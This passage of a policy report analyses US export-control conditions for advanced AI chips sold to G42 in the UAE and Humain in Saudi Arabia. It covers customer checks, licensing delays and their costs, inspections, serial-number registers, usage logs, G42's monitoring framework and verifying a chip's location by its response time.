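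A limit on volume is a sensible compromise because operators can measure it. It allows small commercial users while covering anyone who rents enough chips to train a serious model. BIS chose this approach in November, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. BIS can still license large rentals for other purposes. For the Gulf, the best condition would combine the volume threshold with the Carnegie ban on military and intelligence use at any size.

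### Checking the customers

The volume limit works only if operators know who their customers are. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the November rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries to identify their end users. This helps with openly Chinese customers, but a customer with a parent company in Singapore and a more distant owner in China needs closer checking.

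BIS could reuse wording from its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China in Gulf licences. That policy requires the final recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have an ultimate parent there (Federal Register, 2026). It would be odd to set weaker requirements for a Gulf company buying more powerful chips.

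Checking names against the Entity List is not enough. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Washington had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed action on Megaspeed for a similar reason, according to ABC News. If a Gulf licence barred only listed companies, its protection would depend on US-China diplomacy. Barring customers based on their headquarters and ultimate parent avoids most of that problem.

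No licence has imposed such terms on G42 since July, so they would have to go into the April 2027 renewal of its approval or into a separate agreement.

### Bills in Congress

BIS (2026) says the November rule brings the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule still controls remote access indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply the chips to the data centre. A bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to remote access itself. ABC News reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House, but it had not become law.

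Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. This could help where Microsoft or Oracle runs the service in the Gulf, but would help less where G42 or Humain does. Both bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

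### Commitments from the host governments

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want partner governments to adopt their own strong legal controls on technology exports to China and other countries of concern. A Gulf company can promise not to divert chips, but only its government can make diversion a crime under domestic law. With such laws, Emirati customs officers could stop a suspicious container in Dubai, and prosecutors could charge a local trading company that American courts cannot easily reach.

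BIS cited the UAE's existing export-control system when it eased the rules in July. But export-control laws are of limited use if a government is reluctant to enforce them for fear of embarrassing a company it owns. Washington could ask the UAE for evidence of enforcement, such as the number of shipments stopped and cases brought each year.

The two analysts give export law the highest priority in India and Southeast Asia, where smuggling is a larger concern, and investment the highest priority in the Gulf. They want limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies, and on Chinese investment in the Gulf that could give Chinese funds access to sensitive technology. They argue that billions of dollars from sovereign wealth funds could speed up China's progress, and that this investment would be unfair to American investors, who face US limits on financing the same industries.

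In at least one clear Saudi case, Lawfare reports that the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, took part in a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. The whole round was not much larger than the $293 million loan for about 25 MW of Humain's chips. A few deals of this size would not transform Chinese AI, particularly while Chinese developers are short of advanced chips as well as money. Large and repeated investments in Chinese chipmaking would be more worrying, because they could ease the chip shortage that gives Washington its leverage.

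A commitment to limit investment also has to bind the whole state. If it covered only G42, the UAE could comply by moving a Chinese stake to another fund under the same official, as happened in 2024. The commitment should name the sovereign funds and state companies it covers and require them to disclose their holdings, including those held through outside fund managers.

The United States does not seem to have obtained much of this from the UAE. Just Security found no visible Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, so the United States has more room to ask it for such concessions.

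### Wider diplomatic requests

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also list requests that have little to do with chips. Washington could ask both countries to stop military exercises with China, and ask the UAE to cancel any suspected Chinese military facilities in a way outsiders can verify. It could also seek limits on Huawei in 5G networks across the Gulf, less support for armed proxies, more backing at the United Nations, better access for US forces and lower trade barriers.

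The analysts offer these as options and acknowledge that linking so many issues has drawbacks. Negotiators may trade a security term for something more visible, such as a UN vote. Also, few Gulf officials would believe that Washington would halt billions of dollars in chip sales because their country had abstained on a resolution.

If a suspected Chinese military facility could support intelligence collection near a data centre hosting American models, it bears directly on whether the chips should go there at all. It is harder to judge whether Huawei's role in the networks that carry the data centre's traffic does too. The other requests should be handled through ordinary diplomacy, where a refusal would not put the chip conditions at risk.

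## Delivery timelines

Every concession Washington asks for takes time to negotiate, and AI chips lose value while the buyer waits. G42 and Humain waited six months from the May 2025 deals to their first approvals. The delay came partly from security questions, but also from disputes inside the Trump administration and pressure over Gulf investment in the United States.

### From announcement to working computer

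After two governments agree on chip sales in principle, a supplier applies for a licence and BIS decides whether to approve it. Nvidia and its contractors make the chips, the supplier ships them, and the buyer installs them in a building with enough power. Many of these stages can overlap. For example, G42 started building long before it had a licence.

| Stage | Who mainly controls it | G42 | Humain |
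|---|---|---|---|
| Government agreement | Both governments | 15 May 2025 | Investment commitment 13 May 2025; AI memorandum 18 November 2025 |
| Licence application | Supplier | Date not public | Date not public |
| Approval | BIS | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Manufacture | Nvidia and its contractors | Dates not public | Dates not public |
| Shipment | Supplier | First batch by July 2026 | First shipment by 29 December 2025 |
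| Installation | Buyer | First two campus buildings finished by 8 December 2026 | Some chips reportedly in use by July 2026 |
| Power connection | Buyer and local utility | First 200 MW being commissioned in December 2026 | Loan for up to 1 GW of grid connections signed 8 November 2026 |

Without the application dates, outsiders cannot tell how much of the six months BIS spent reviewing the sales and how much passed before anyone had applied.

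Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the arrival of the company's first chips on 29 December, 40 days after the approval, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Making advanced chips from scratch takes longer than that, so Nvidia had presumably built or reserved them already.

G42's deliveries are harder to date. UAE Preferred's undated notice, *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips*, attributes the news to the Emirati ambassador in Washington. It links the chips to G42 and Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster planned for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus. Just Security reports that only this "first batch", of unknown size, had reached G42 before the July 2026 rule. G42 could therefore have waited nearly eight months after approval for its first chips, or much less.

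American companies in the UAE got chips sooner. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there under Biden-era licences. BIS reportedly licensed further exports to US customers in early October 2025, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* from AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf. The preliminary UAE agreement envisaged 500,000 chips a year from 2025, but the first licences after it came in October, so shipments that year almost certainly fell far short.

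Construction on the Abu Dhabi campus went ahead before the licences were issued. Informa Connect notes that by October 2025 G42 had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and described the work as ahead of schedule. On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. The site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems before normal use. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* had reported that the first phase was expected to be operating by the end of the year. That date now looks hard to meet.

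Informa Connect estimates that the first 200 MW will use about 100,000 GB300s. G42's November 2025 approval would have covered only about a third of those chips, or half if we use Just Security's lower estimate of chips per megawatt. G42 and the American companies on the UAE list have not needed licences since July, so chip supply or unfinished buildings are now more likely than licensing to limit deliveries there.

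Electricity may be the limit in Saudi Arabia. Humain had started building in Riyadh and Dammam by 2025, with up to 100 MW planned for each site and an opening expected in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Nexithon Technologies argues that the kingdom has plenty of chip announcements but too few power connections that arrive on time. Financing has also been slow. Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund signed a non-binding framework in January 2026 but did not agree on the first loans under it until November.

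### Why the approvals took six months

AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* lists China's role in the region among the causes of the delay, and G42's reported ties to Huawei gave officials a specific reason for caution. Those ties don't explain why Humain, which launched only in May 2025 and had no comparable history, waited just as long.

The timing and size of the approvals suggest that diplomacy mattered at least as much as security review. The Commerce Department approved the same quantity of chips for both companies on the same day, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. Independent reviews of two such different companies would be unlikely to reach the same figure on the same day. AGSI thinks the visit "jumpstarted" cooperation.

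When BIS announced the approvals after a six-month wait, it was still discussing the security requirements with both companies. Amin nevertheless wrote that Humain had received "the full export control approvals", in a post quoted in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

Officials also disagreed about whether the sales were a good idea. AGSI expected resistance from advocates of an "America First" AI policy, who would not put other countries' rapid progress ahead of American needs. Members of both parties in Congress worried about Chinese influence in the Gulf. According to Just Security, opaque dealmaking also led critics to associate the exports with corruption and brought more political scrutiny.

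Gulf governments had also promised to invest in the United States, and Commerce reportedly authorised the sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its pledges. Fortune calls the Emirati commitment outsized for a country whose annual output is about $540 billion. In G42's statement on the approval, chief executive Peng Xiao promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE.

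A promise to match investment in the United States can delay chip deliveries for reasons unrelated to security. Suppose G42 wanted 35,000 chips for Abu Dhabi and had to finance a similar data centre in Texas first. A slow grid connection in Texas would then delay the licence for Abu Dhabi, even if G42 had met every security condition.

The evidence for Saudi Arabia is more circumstantial. The crown prince raised the country's investment commitment from $600 billion to $1 trillion during the November visit, and Commerce announced the approval the same week. No public evidence shows that one was a condition of the other.

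Gulf investment in American data centres does not make chips in Abu Dhabi harder to steal or divert, though the US government may reasonably want it. The two governments could cover the investment in a separate agreement with its own dates, so that a buyer that had met the security conditions would know that a dispute over a sovereign fund's spending would not delay its licence.

### How the war changed construction times

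The war with Iran began at the end of February 2026, so it cannot have caused the six-month wait for approvals or anything that happened in the three months after they were granted. It could have delayed later shipments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe disruption at the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and some data centre developers in the region changed their in-person work requirements for safety reasons.

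State-backed Emirati companies still kept working on the campus, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Some buyers may also have been in less of a hurry. Just Security saw signs of weaker demand for the most advanced chips, and the UAE's AI minister said the country was expanding at a measured pace rather than building "blindly" before customers appeared.

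Before the war, speed was the UAE's main advantage. Just Security reports that connecting a 100 MW data centre took an average of about 22 months there, compared with 24 in the United States. These figures come from the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues and cover the time from announcement or the start of construction until the first chips are running. In the model, bringing the full 100 MW into use takes another year.

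The 22-month estimate has little direct evidence behind it. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* noted that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States.

The Abu Dhabi campus now provides a rough check on the 22-month estimate. G42 finished the first buildings almost 19 months after the project was unveiled in May 2025. If chips are running there by mid-March 2027, the project will have matched the estimate despite the war. The campus may not be typical, because Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put a favoured project first.

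Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled two scenarios for the war, comparing a data centre's lifetime value, after costs, with that of a similar American one.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
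| Value compared with a US data centre | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Just Security cites the short-war assumptions, which are enough to turn a small Emirati advantage into a small disadvantage. The delay probably accounts for most of this change. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American data centre about $178 million and a one-year delay about $550 million, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. By contrast, a 10% rise in non-computing capital costs adds only about 2% to total capital spending, because computing equipment makes up about 80% of it.

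The assumed insurance cost may be too low. After the war began, one estimate put the price of insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, a nineteenfold rise. If that is an annual price and the operator insures the whole site, it is ten times the short-war rate. Prices may have fallen since, and operators may insure only part of a site.

GovAI's cost comparison is another reason to think the UAE depends on building quickly to attract companies. GovAI found that building and running a 100 MW data centre costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States, where energy is cheaper. The comparison left out differences in how long large sites take to connect to the grid. If the UAE cannot build faster, subsidies or strong local demand could still attract companies.

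### What a late chip costs

If a chip stays competitive for four years after its release, a buyer who receives it a year late loses a quarter of that period.

The loss of income is larger because a chip earns most when it is new. Suppose it earns $100 in its first year and 30% less each year than the year before. Over four years it would earn about $253. A buyer that missed the first year would lose $100, about 40% of the total.

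Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour and that customers use it 70% of the time, which comes to about $61,000 a year. At those rates, 35,000 chips would bring G42 or Humain about $2.1 billion in revenue in the first year.

The $2.1 billion is much more than the $550 million that the same model gives for a year's delay. One reason is that the larger figure is revenue before costs. Another is that the model's delayed operator also buys its chips later and still uses them for four years. A buyer's loss therefore depends on what it has already committed.

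A 100 MW data centre would cost $4 billion, based on a tenth of the middle of Soliman's cost range for a gigawatt. About $3.2 billion would go on computing equipment and $0.8 billion on everything else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of capital for large technology companies at about 6% a year after inflation.

If the buyer has already paid for the equipment, a year's delay costs about $192 million in tied-up capital. This is the worst position for the buyer, which can't use the chips or easily get its money back, and will earn less from them later because they will be a year older when they arrive.

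A buyer that has not yet paid for its chips has $0.8 billion tied up in an empty building, which costs it about $48 million over a year's delay. It may also have to pay staff and honour a power contract. Its income starts a year late, but it can ask for a lower price because the chips are no longer new.

If the buyer can switch to a newer model, it still loses a year's income but gets chips with a full four years of use ahead of them. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two years, so a one-year delay can be long enough for the next generation to appear. A buyer that has no building and has not paid for any chips may lose very little by waiting. Humain already plans to move from Blackwell to Vera Rubin chips in 2027.

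Switching has its own costs. New chips may need different cooling or power equipment, and other customers may be ahead in the queue.

Buyers can reduce these losses without help from the US government. Humain could negotiate with Nvidia to pay on delivery and to be allowed to switch to a newer chip if a licence takes more than six months. Nvidia would want something in return, but it can usually sell a delayed chip to another buyer more easily than Humain can find another supplier.

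### A standard interval between approval and delivery

In a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman asks the Commerce Department to define the time between approval and delivery. He argues that "regulatory fog" often delays major infrastructure projects and that AI chips perform at their peak only briefly. With a clear timeline, the chips could arrive just as the building that will house them is ready. He does not say how long the wait should be.

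He is right about the cost of waiting, but his proposal does not cover the six months before approval, the longest publicly confirmed wait. Humain's first chips arrived within 40 days of approval, so a standard interval of, say, 90 days would not have sped up that delivery.

His case is stronger for G42, whose first batch may have taken months, and for later deliveries to both companies. AGSI asked in November 2025 whether Washington had privately agreed to a longer schedule of exports or had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. A company planning a gigawatt of capacity needs to know which, because arranging power and loans makes sense only if the chips will come, even if they come as late as 2028.

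BIS announces approvals before settling the conditions, which also makes it hard to tell what causes a delay after approval. If G42 receives chips five months after an approval, Nvidia may have been slow to deliver, or BIS may still have been negotiating. BIS should settle the conditions before approving the sale. Most of the time between approval and delivery would then be a commercial matter between the supplier and the buyer.

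### Would a deadline weaken security review?

Officials reviewing a sale of 35,000 chips may need to visit the site, trace the buyer's owners and question the host government. With a fixed deadline, they might approve the sale before finishing these checks.

How serious this is depends on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the licence were granted automatically, a dishonest applicant could benefit from answering slowly. Automatic refusal would be safer, but an agency that disliked the sale could block it by waiting. A better rule would send the case to a named senior official, who would have two weeks to approve it, refuse it or approve a smaller quantity, and would have to give written reasons. The 30-day period for decisions on the UAE list has no such step.

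The worry is most justified for obscure buyers. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and did not blacklist the company until November 2026. No workable licensing deadline would allow an inquiry that long. But officials do not need to prove wrongdoing to refuse a licence. If they still have serious doubts after four months, they can refuse and let the buyer reapply with better evidence.

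For the Gulf deals, a deadline would probably have done more to reduce political delays than to speed up the security review, because officials would have had to settle their disagreements or take them to someone who could. The deadline could vary with the risk, perhaps 60 days for a repeat delivery to a site BIS had already examined and 120 days for a new buyer. BIS would need enough staff to meet these deadlines. Otherwise, it would rush approvals or refuse many applications.

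### A decision date or a delivery date?

BIS can promise a date for its own decision but not for delivery, because Nvidia decides which customers get chips first and the buyer has to finish the building. To guarantee a delivery date, Washington might have to make Nvidia put Humain ahead of American customers.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if delivery schedules are fixed in advance, chips could arrive before the data centres have power and sit in warehouses. That would waste money, and a warehouse is probably easier to steal from than a guarded data centre whose operator would notice a missing server. It would make more sense to ship chips only once the data centre can receive them securely. A firm guarantee would also make it harder for the US government to withhold deliveries from a buyer that broke the terms.

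A deadline for BIS's decision gives the buyer much of what Soliman wants. Suppose Humain wants new chips running on 1 October 2027. If installation takes 30 days, delivery takes 40 days, as it did in 2025, and BIS has 120 days to decide, the supplier must apply by about 25 March. It should apply earlier for Vera Rubin chips, because a new model may be in short supply.

Washington could also promise not to delay an approved shipment except for reasons listed in the licence. The contract between Nvidia and the buyer would still set the delivery date and any compensation for missing it.

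The clock for the decision should stop only when officials cannot properly assess the sale. That would cover cases in which:

- the applicant has not answered a written question
- the buyer changes its ownership, site, main customers or choice of chip
- the host government has not allowed a site visit or given a required assurance
- officials receive specific evidence of diversion and need time to check it
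- fighting makes it unsafe to inspect the site

BIS should tell the applicant in writing when the clock stops and what would restart it. If the evidence is secret, BIS could give the general reason for the pause. A cap on the total length of pauses, perhaps 90 days, would prevent officials from asking one question after another to avoid deciding. After that, the senior official would have to decide using the available evidence.

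Disagreements between agencies, unmet investment pledges and forthcoming state visits should not pause the review period. These were among the apparent causes of delay in 2025, and none would have prevented officials from assessing a data centre's security.

These rules would matter most to Saudi buyers and unlisted Emirati companies, which still need licences. G42 faces a different timing problem because its approval expires on 6 April 2027. If BIS waits until the last week to announce a renewal, suppliers won't know whether an order placed in January for delivery in May will need a licence. BIS could avoid this if it announced its decision by early February.

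## Reporting and verification

BIS can approve a sale on time and still not know where the chips are a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is almost four times what BIS approved for G42 and Humain together. Epoch AI based the low end on indictments and investigative reporting. The higher figures are less certain because they allow for undetected smuggling. The estimate covers every route into China and is not evidence that any chips went through the Gulf.

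Sellers' assurances have been unreliable. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Washington can draw on six main kinds of evidence.

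| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | How many chips the operator says it has, and where | Whether the report is true | Operator |
| Serial-number inventories | Which chips should be at each site | Whether a label is on a genuine chip | Supplier, operator and any later owner |
| Inspections | Whether working chips are in the building that day | What happens between visits or at undeclared sites | Operator and host government |
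| Customer records | Who rents the chips, on paper | Concealed owners, or what customers do | Operator and customers |
| Location checks | Whether a running chip is within a certain distance of a server | The position of a chip in transit or switched off | Chipmaker, operator and whoever runs the servers |
| Logs of computing use | How much computing each customer used | The purpose, or any use missing from the log | Operator |

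Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate most of these methods and conclude that a determined cheat could evade any one of them. They recommend combining several, with cheap continuous checks to flag problems and inspections to investigate them.

### Reports and serial numbers

The Carnegie terms would require buyers to report regularly where their chips are, and BIS already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in its validated end-user programme. Such reports are easy to produce, but BIS needs other records to check them against. If Humain reported 18,000 chips in Riyadh, BIS could compare that figure with licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, while an inspector needs to know what should be in the building now. Chips shipped directly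 from an Asian factory to the Gulf may not appear in US export filings.

A central register of serial numbers would solve much of this. Nvidia would enter each chip at sale, the operator would confirm its arrival, and any later owner would record the transfer. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. That would matter most for G42, which no longer needs licences.

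A register is also more practical in the Gulf than in most places, because a few large companies hold most of the chips in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Elsewhere, many chips pass through distributors and a wide network of small resellers.

Paper records are easy to forge, and Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks as weak on their own. An auditor can still trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. These records are most useful between the factory and the server hall, when the chips are in crates and cannot respond to an electronic check.

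### What inspectors should look for

A 2026 US indictment shows how smugglers might fool inspectors. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and replace them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

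An inspector who only reads labels could miss a replica chip. A better check is to switch the chip on and test its cryptographic key. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique key, which it can use to sign a random number that the inspector has just supplied. A replica has no such key. The inspector should also check the identity of everyone who shows them round.

Inspections also work better with little notice, because an operator missing 500 chips could borrow 500 from another site if it had two weeks to prepare. But American inspectors need the host government's consent to work in Riyadh. A licence condition could require the operator to open the building within 24 hours, and an agreement between the governments could give inspectors standing permission to enter the country.

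BIS or an auditor could inspect a site remotely, without travel, by watching through fixed cameras or by telling an employee with a camera which rack to open next. An operator might now use AI to fake the live video, so auditors should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just read out. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection below an in-person visit.

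The two researchers also suggest that BIS pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a US embassy or consulate. An owner who had sold the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen would struggle to get them back in time. They rate this method highly effective, but their evidence that it would cause little disruption comes from older A100 and H100 chips. Shipping GB300 chips would be more awkward because Nvidia mounts several processors on one board in a liquid-cooled rack.

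None of these inspections, even if done perfectly, would find a secret site such as a warehouse that G42 had never declared. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a clandestine weapons programme. The register would at least show that chips were missing from where they should be.

### How many chips to sample

Suppose a data centre should hold 35,000 GB300s but 350 of them, or 1%, are missing. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. The chance that the first chip is there is 34,650/35,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 34,649/34,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the inspectors find every chip they ask for. That chance drops just below 5% after 297 chips, so a sample of this size gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one chip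 missing.

| Share of the 35,000 chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,750 chips) | 59 | 90 |
| 1% (350 chips) | 297 | 456 |
| 0.1% (35 chips) | About 2,870 | About 4,310 |

The size of the site has almost no effect on how many chips inspectors need to check. At a site ten times larger with 1% missing, they would need to check 298. The sample has to be large mainly when inspectors are looking for very small losses. A 1% target seems reasonable here, because 350 GB300s equal at least 875 H100s, slightly more than the roughly 760 that BIS treats as a significant volume in its remote-access rule.

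The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose chips from the register, because a sample of the chips they find in the building will never include a missing one. The calculation also assumes they can recognise a replica. If they spot only half of the replicas they examine, they need to sample about 600 chips.

A missing chip does not prove theft either, since operators replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year. If the register were a year out of date, a sample of 297 chips from it would have roughly a three in four chance of including at least one that an honest operator could not produce. The operator therefore needs to record every replacement and keep the faulty chip, or proof of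 what happened to it.

Thieves might also take whole racks. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72, so 350 chips would fill about five of the site's 486 racks. Inspectors could count every rack in a few hours and then use the sample to look for replicas or partly emptied racks.

### Customer records and usage logs

A barred customer could use the chips from abroad even if all 35,000 were in place. To check for this, an auditor would compare the operator's customer files with company registries and sanctions lists, though a new shell company may pass. The auditor can also check whether a customer's use makes sense for its business, but a sophisticated buyer could pass this check by acquiring a real company with a plausible need for computing.

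Usage logs add a measurement. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers calculate each customer's total computing from four numbers:

*Total operations = peak operations per second × share of that peak actually used × seconds of use × number of chips*

If each chip's peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a customer who rents 1,000 GB300s for 30 days and uses 40% of their capacity performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The auditor can check this result against the customer's bills. If the customer was charged for 1,000 chips but the log shows 200, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

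The total is useful for judging whether someone could have trained a large model, but the threshold in BIS's November rule is based on computing power at a given moment. A Chinese company renting 1,000 GB300s for one day uses about as much computing as one renting 33 for a month, yet only the first rental exceeds the threshold. Operators should therefore record both the total and the largest number of chips each customer had at once.

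Neither number is enough to determine what the customer was doing. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of computing. A customer could also divide a large job among several providers. G42, Microsoft and Oracle would have to share customer data to detect this, which competitors may resist unless the law requires it.

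### G42's Assurance Compute Framework

G42 has proposed to monitor much of this itself. On 23 February 2026 it announced an Assurance Compute Framework for the American AI chips in its data centres. It linked the plan to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that the UAE had joined in January.

The centrepiece is a "common operating picture", a continuously updated view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 described three main functions:

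- **Location:** verifying where the regulated hardware is and that G42 still has physical control of it.
- **Use:** showing how G42 has deployed the chips and whether the end use is authorised.
- **Contact with regulators:** giving the relevant authorities "structured engagement channels".

G42 also planned to track computing use cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that an AI model reads or writes. Such a system might record that a customer's model processed two billion tokens on a certain group of chips on Tuesday, then sign the record so that any later change could be detected. G42 did not explain the design in that much detail.

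In the announcement, G42 stated its "intent to develop and implement" the framework and did not claim that any part was already working. The Emirati ambassador did not confirm the arrival of the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips until May, so there may have been few or no GB300s to monitor in February.

Later accounts suggest some progress. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* (July 2026 or later) describes G42 as "piloting" the common operating picture. Avellar and Grunewald still called the framework "under development" in September. Neither gives the number of chips in the pilot or establishes that American officials can log in and see anything. The embassy says that every token is being tracked, but it is promoting the partnership and offers no test results.

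Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the day after G42 announced it. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg called it "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". Helberg said the common operating picture could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly.

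The word "could" matters because he was describing a system that G42 had agreed to build. He also works for the State Department, while BIS enforces the export rules. The framework is voluntary, so G42 would not obviously break US export rules if it delayed the system or switched part of it off.

G42 would supply the data and has not publicly named an outside auditor. Cryptography alone doesn't solve this problem, because a signature shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was signed. The record may have been false or incomplete from the start. If G42's own software writes the log and G42 holds the signing keys, the company could run a job for a barred customer and leave the job out of the log.

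The US government could test the data against evidence that G42 does not control. Nvidia could supply a list of the chips it had sold, and inspectors could check a random sample against the locations on G42's display. They could also compare the chips' activity logs with the site's electricity use. If the logs showed the chips idle for most of a weekend while the site drew nearly full power, someone would have to explain the difference. The power readings should come from a meter the auditor has sealed, because the Emirati state controls both the utilities and much of G42.

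If the framework works as G42 described, American officials would see far more than they would in a half-yearly report, and a false entry would leave a permanent record. BIS could ask for a live demonstration, using chips and customers it selects, before deciding whether to extend G42's approval in April 2027.

### Locating a chip by its response time

An outside party could check the location of G42's chips without relying on G42's records. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its built-in key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the message being sent, the signal has travelled at most about 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 400 km from the server.

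A quick response from a chip limits how far away it can be, as Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shenzhen is roughly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 60 milliseconds through fibre. A quick enough response can therefore rule out China. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Abu Dhabi.

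Several landmark servers together can estimate a chip's position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the system would convert the delay for each server into a distance and find where the distances meet. Published experiments have reached a median error below 100 km. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision".

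An error of 100 km hardly matters for detecting smuggling from the Gulf to China. Iran is harder to rule out for chips exported to the UAE, because the Iranian mainland is only about 250 km from Abu Dhabi. A 4-millisecond reply could not exclude Iran, but a reply within 1 millisecond would place the chip no more than 100 km from the landmark server. To get a reply that fast, the server would have to be very close to the data centre and the chip would have to respond almost instantly.

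GPS is more precise than the response-time method, but it works badly for locating chips because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The response-time method also reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing, which may make it easier for Gulf customers to accept.

It has several weaknesses:

- **Transit and storage:** a chip in a crate cannot reply, so smugglers could divert it before anyone installed it.
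- **Silence:** a chip that stops replying may be in China, broken or simply switched off.
- **False distances:** a smuggler can add delay to hide a chip's location. If the system assumes ordinary internet routes, a faster private cable can also make a distant chip seem closer.
- **Compromised servers:** whoever controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements.

A private cable cannot get around a strict distance limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, because a signal can travel at most 600 km each way in a 4-millisecond round trip. The limit does not stop a thief from copying a chip's secret key and using it to answer from a machine in Abu Dhabi.

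The idea of verifying AI chips' locations gained attention in 2024 through *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works. Citing the institute's research, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate the method as highly effective and think it could be ready in about a year.

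CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University centre that published Chavez's brief, is more cautious. It recommends response-time checks backed by physical inspections as the best available combination, but argues that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It predicts that the checks will mainly generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. That view seems better, because BIS can use an alert to decide which site to visit but not to prove what happened there.

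The two reports also differ on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which already have the technical knowledge. CSET prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the stronger case, because Nvidia could lose a large customer by reporting a problem. Nvidia would still have to help, since it controls the chips' software.

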